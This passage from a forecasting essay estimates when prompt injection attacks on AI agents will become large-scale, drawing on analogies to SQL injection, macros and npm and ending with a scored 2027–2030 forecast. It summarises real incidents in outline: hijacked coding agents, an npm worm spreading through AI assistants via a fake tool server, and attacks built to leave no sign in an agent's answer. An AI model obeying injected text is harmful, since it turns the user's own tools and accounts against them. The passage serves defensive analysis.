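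### The dispute over the right analogy

People who accept these differences still disagree about what agents resemble. Steve Newman's 2025 Second Thoughts essay, *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, compares agents to Windows 95, in which any program could alter any file. Closing off that access would have broken thousands of programs, so Microsoft spent years moving users to a different design, Windows NT, and finished only when Windows XP became common in the 2000s. Newman says the comparison is imperfect because engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, while nobody yet knows how to design a secure language model.

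Prompt injection got its name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed as completely as SQL injection. He instead recommends that a model handling a stranger's text be able to do only what that stranger would be allowed to do.

Brodt and colleagues object that the comparison with SQL injection understates the damage. SQL injection mostly affects one database, whereas a hijacked agent can misuse every tool and account it can reach. They argue that attacks on agents have more in common with script injection, in which an attacker gets an application to run a hostile script, and they classify the resulting attacks as malware. They therefore recommend defences at every stage of an attack, since a filter on incoming text will sometimes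 fail.

A forecaster could support almost any conclusion by choosing the right comparison, because each analogy suggests a different future. If agents are like Windows 95, a safer design could replace today's within about a decade of being invented. Malware has never gone away. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare, according to David C.

Scoring several cases in advance limits this freedom, because a fixed rule then sets how much each case counts. It also shows how much a disputed case matters. For example, adding SQL injection to the four older technologies, with better defaults arriving at least ten years after the first attacks, would raise the median wait for a default only from 9.0 to 9.9 years. This safeguard is incomplete, because whoever chooses and scores the cases usually knows how they turned out.

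The disagreement is mostly about defences. David C rejects SQL injection as a guide to how to defend agents, but still uses its history to warn of a similar wave of breaches. The older technologies are therefore more useful for predicting when the first large attack will come than for predicting when protection will be on by default.

### Forecasting npm without npm

A forecaster can test the method on a technology whose outcome is known, such as npm. The test would use only the histories of macros, plug-ins and extensions to forecast npm's future from July 2017, when its first confirmed attack in the wild occurred.

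For those three technologies, the waits for a first mass outbreak or large loss totaled 15.2 years. From that total, the formula used for agents gives a median wait of 4.0 years, or mid-2021. The hijacking of ua-parser-js came in October 2021, after 4.2 years. The close match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because the forecast's 80% range ran from six months to 17.5 years.

By July 2017, extensions had received a default protection after 3.8 years and most plug-ins after 9.9 years, while macros still had none after 22. The Kaplan–Meier median was 9.9 years, which put the forecast for npm at mid-2027. npm 12 arrived in July 2026, about a year before the forecast date. Counting Word 2000 as the default protection for macros would have moved the forecast to 2021, five years too early.

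The forecast of what would happen was only partly right. Extensions were the closest match, and attackers had already bought popular ones to reach their users. Something similar happened on npm in 2018, when someone took over the event-stream package. The history of extensions also suggested that npm would adopt store review and permission prompts. npm now has a kind of permission prompt for approving install scripts, but it never adopted review like the Chrome store's.

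A forecaster should have been able to predict worms from the history of macro viruses, but not when they would appear. The first npm worm in the wild came 9.5 years after Sam Saccone's demonstration. Later worms did not always depend on installation. Heaton (2026) explains in *The worm you catch by opening a file* that opening an infected project in a code editor could trigger the ChainDrop worm. A forecast that considered only installation would have missed this route of infection.

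The method looks less accurate when the test is repeated for each technology. The table shows the forecast for each one based on the other three. All waits are in years from the first attack in the wild.

| Technology left out | First large attack: forecast | Actual | Default protection: forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macros | 4.1 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 27.0 |
| Plug-ins | 3.2 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
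| Extensions | 3.8 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| npm packages | 4.0 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 9.0 |

The forecasts for large attacks are all within a factor of about two, but those for default protections are off by a factor of about three for macros and extensions. Even this test is easier than real forecasting, because it uses later technologies to predict earlier ones and relies on milestones chosen with the results already known.

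### How published predictions turned out

In August 2025, Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* quoted Google's Andy Wen calling real-world prompt injection attacks "exceedingly rare". Newman wrote in an essay soon afterwards that there were no known instances outside researchers' tests, apart from clumsy attempts to get AI tools to praise research papers. Both statements look about right. Two months later, injected instructions were still scarce in the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, and very few were aimed at theft or destruction.

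Newman was also right that the quiet period would not last. PCs went on sale in the late 1970s, and viruses became a serious problem 10 to 15 years later. Attackers hijacked Cline's agent only three years after researchers first demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Bing Chat.

Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection in 2025 (*ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*). Most named malicious code or stolen data. Yiming Zhang guessed that damage would stay below $10 million, and known losses from that year were far below that. Juliette Pluto predicted that no indirect prompt injection in the wild would make the news in two major publications. Pluto's prediction is a good one to use in forecasting because anyone can check it in the publications' archives.

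In April 2026 Google predicted that attacks would soon grow in both scale and sophistication. The prediction about sophistication seems right. The fake payment page that Zscaler found in July was more elaborate than the crude commands found in Google's scan, and by August criminals were selling attack tools. Testing the prediction about scale would require another scan like Google's.

Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within the year, meaning a catastrophe that happens because people have got used to taking a risk without being harmed. The worst version would be a prompt injection worm that added itself to its victims' software packages. Willison admitted he had made a similar prediction every six months and it had not come true.

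The closest match so far to the disaster Willison predicted may be SANDWORM_MODE. Antipov (2026), in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, describes it as an npm worm that steals developers' keys and spreads through AI coding assistants, using a fake tool server. Two weeks after that report, Willison still hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year, so he evidently didn't count it. With less than a month left, his prediction looks wrong, but he never said how much damage would count as a disaster. He also predicted that people would "solve" sandboxing in 2026, but in August he agreed that users should still sandbox their coding agents themselves.

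Prediction markets had similar problems. In mid-2025, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance that a computer-use AI agent would be scammed or phished that year at 86% (*Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack*, 2025). The question did not say whether a researcher's staged test would count, so the percentage is a poor guide to real attacks.

In September 2025 another Manifold market, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, gave a 22% chance that a leading model with downloadable weights would reliably resist such attacks by the start of 2026, and 51% by the start of 2027. Very little play money was at stake. Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study hijacked every model of this kind they tried, so even the 22% estimate was probably too high.

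### A worked forecast for 2027 to 2030

The following forecast is an illustration written for this reference. It has three questions about attacks and two about defences. A large or self-spreading attack counts only if a vendor, a national cybersecurity agency or a court confirms it. For routine crime, reports from police or security firms also count. Any attack still unconfirmed six months after the deadline counts as "no". A defence counts only if it stays on by default for at least six months.

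| Question | What must happen | Deadline | Starting estimate | Final range | Forecast to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large attack | One indirect prompt injection campaign succeeds against 10,000 accounts or machines, or costs victims $1 million | End of 2030 | 52% | 65–90% | 80% |
| Routine crime | Unrelated groups use indirect prompt injection for profit, with confirmed victims in four consecutive quarters | End of 2030 | 33% | 50–85% | 70% |
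| Self-spreading attack | Injected text copies itself between agents and hijacks those of 1,000 users in the wild | End of 2030 | 33% | 20–50% | 35% |
| Automatic check | At least three of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft ship their main agent with a check or sandbox on by default for personal and business customers | End of 2027 | 40% | 50–80% | 65% |
| Fixed limit | At least three of those companies use ordinary software to stop outside text from causing payments, messages to new recipients or program runs that the user hasn't allowed | End of 2030 | 33% | 20–45% | 30% |

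**Large attack.** The starting estimate measures the older technologies' waits in calendar time. Measuring them in exposure instead gives 87%, if use of agents triples each year until the end of 2027 and then stops growing. If retraining also halves the rate of successful attacks, the figure falls to 69%. The final forecast is slightly above the midpoint of these two figures because so many agents share the same models.

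**Routine crime.** By the end of 2030, almost five years will have passed since the attack on Cline. Only extensions, one of the four cases, reached routine criminal use that quickly, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 33%. The forecast is much higher because profit-seeking attempts have arguably already appeared in four consecutive quarters. It isn't higher still because victims may never notice an attack. Most successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer.

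**Self-spreading attack.** Among the four older technologies, only macros had a worm or virus of this kind within five years, which again gives 33%. Miessler expects the conditions for a prompt injection worm to be in place by early 2027, when many people will have AI reading their email and texts. Shared models would help such a worm spread, but its text would have to succeed again at each new agent, and vendors could block a known version centrally. These adjustments roughly cancel out.

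**Automatic check.** The starting estimate uses the three cases in which npm or Dependabot had the chance to copy a default from pnpm. Only one, Dependabot's waiting period, came soon enough to meet an equivalent deadline, and Laplace's rule turns one success in three into an estimate of 40%. The forecast is higher because Anthropic and Google are already close to passing the test and can update their agents centrally.

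**Fixed limit.** The starting estimate comes from how long the older technologies took to get a default limit. Central updates or a large attack could speed up adoption, and a limit on actions doesn't require the model to recognise hostile text. However, it would interrupt much of the work people want agents to do, and the older cases suggest that vendors delay such limits for as long as they can. The final forecast is therefore slightly below the starting estimate.

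The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For example, in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The users gave it a 1% chance and it didn't happen, so the forecast scored 0.0001. Easy questions produce good scores, so a score is informative only when compared with the score of another forecast on the same question.

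The starting estimates are the baseline for judging the final forecast. If a large attack happens, the final forecast scores 0.04 on that question and the starting estimate 0.23, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.27, and the adjustments will have made the forecast worse. Even if all five final probabilities are exactly right, the expected average score is 0.21, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Five questions are too few to prove much, especially because a large attack would make several of the other events more likely.

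A forecaster should also update the probabilities each year and score each version separately. If 2027 passes without a large attack, the forecast for one should change only slightly. In the scenario that gives an 87% chance of a large attack by the end of 2030, that chance would fall to 80%, because most of the expected exposure would come after 2027.
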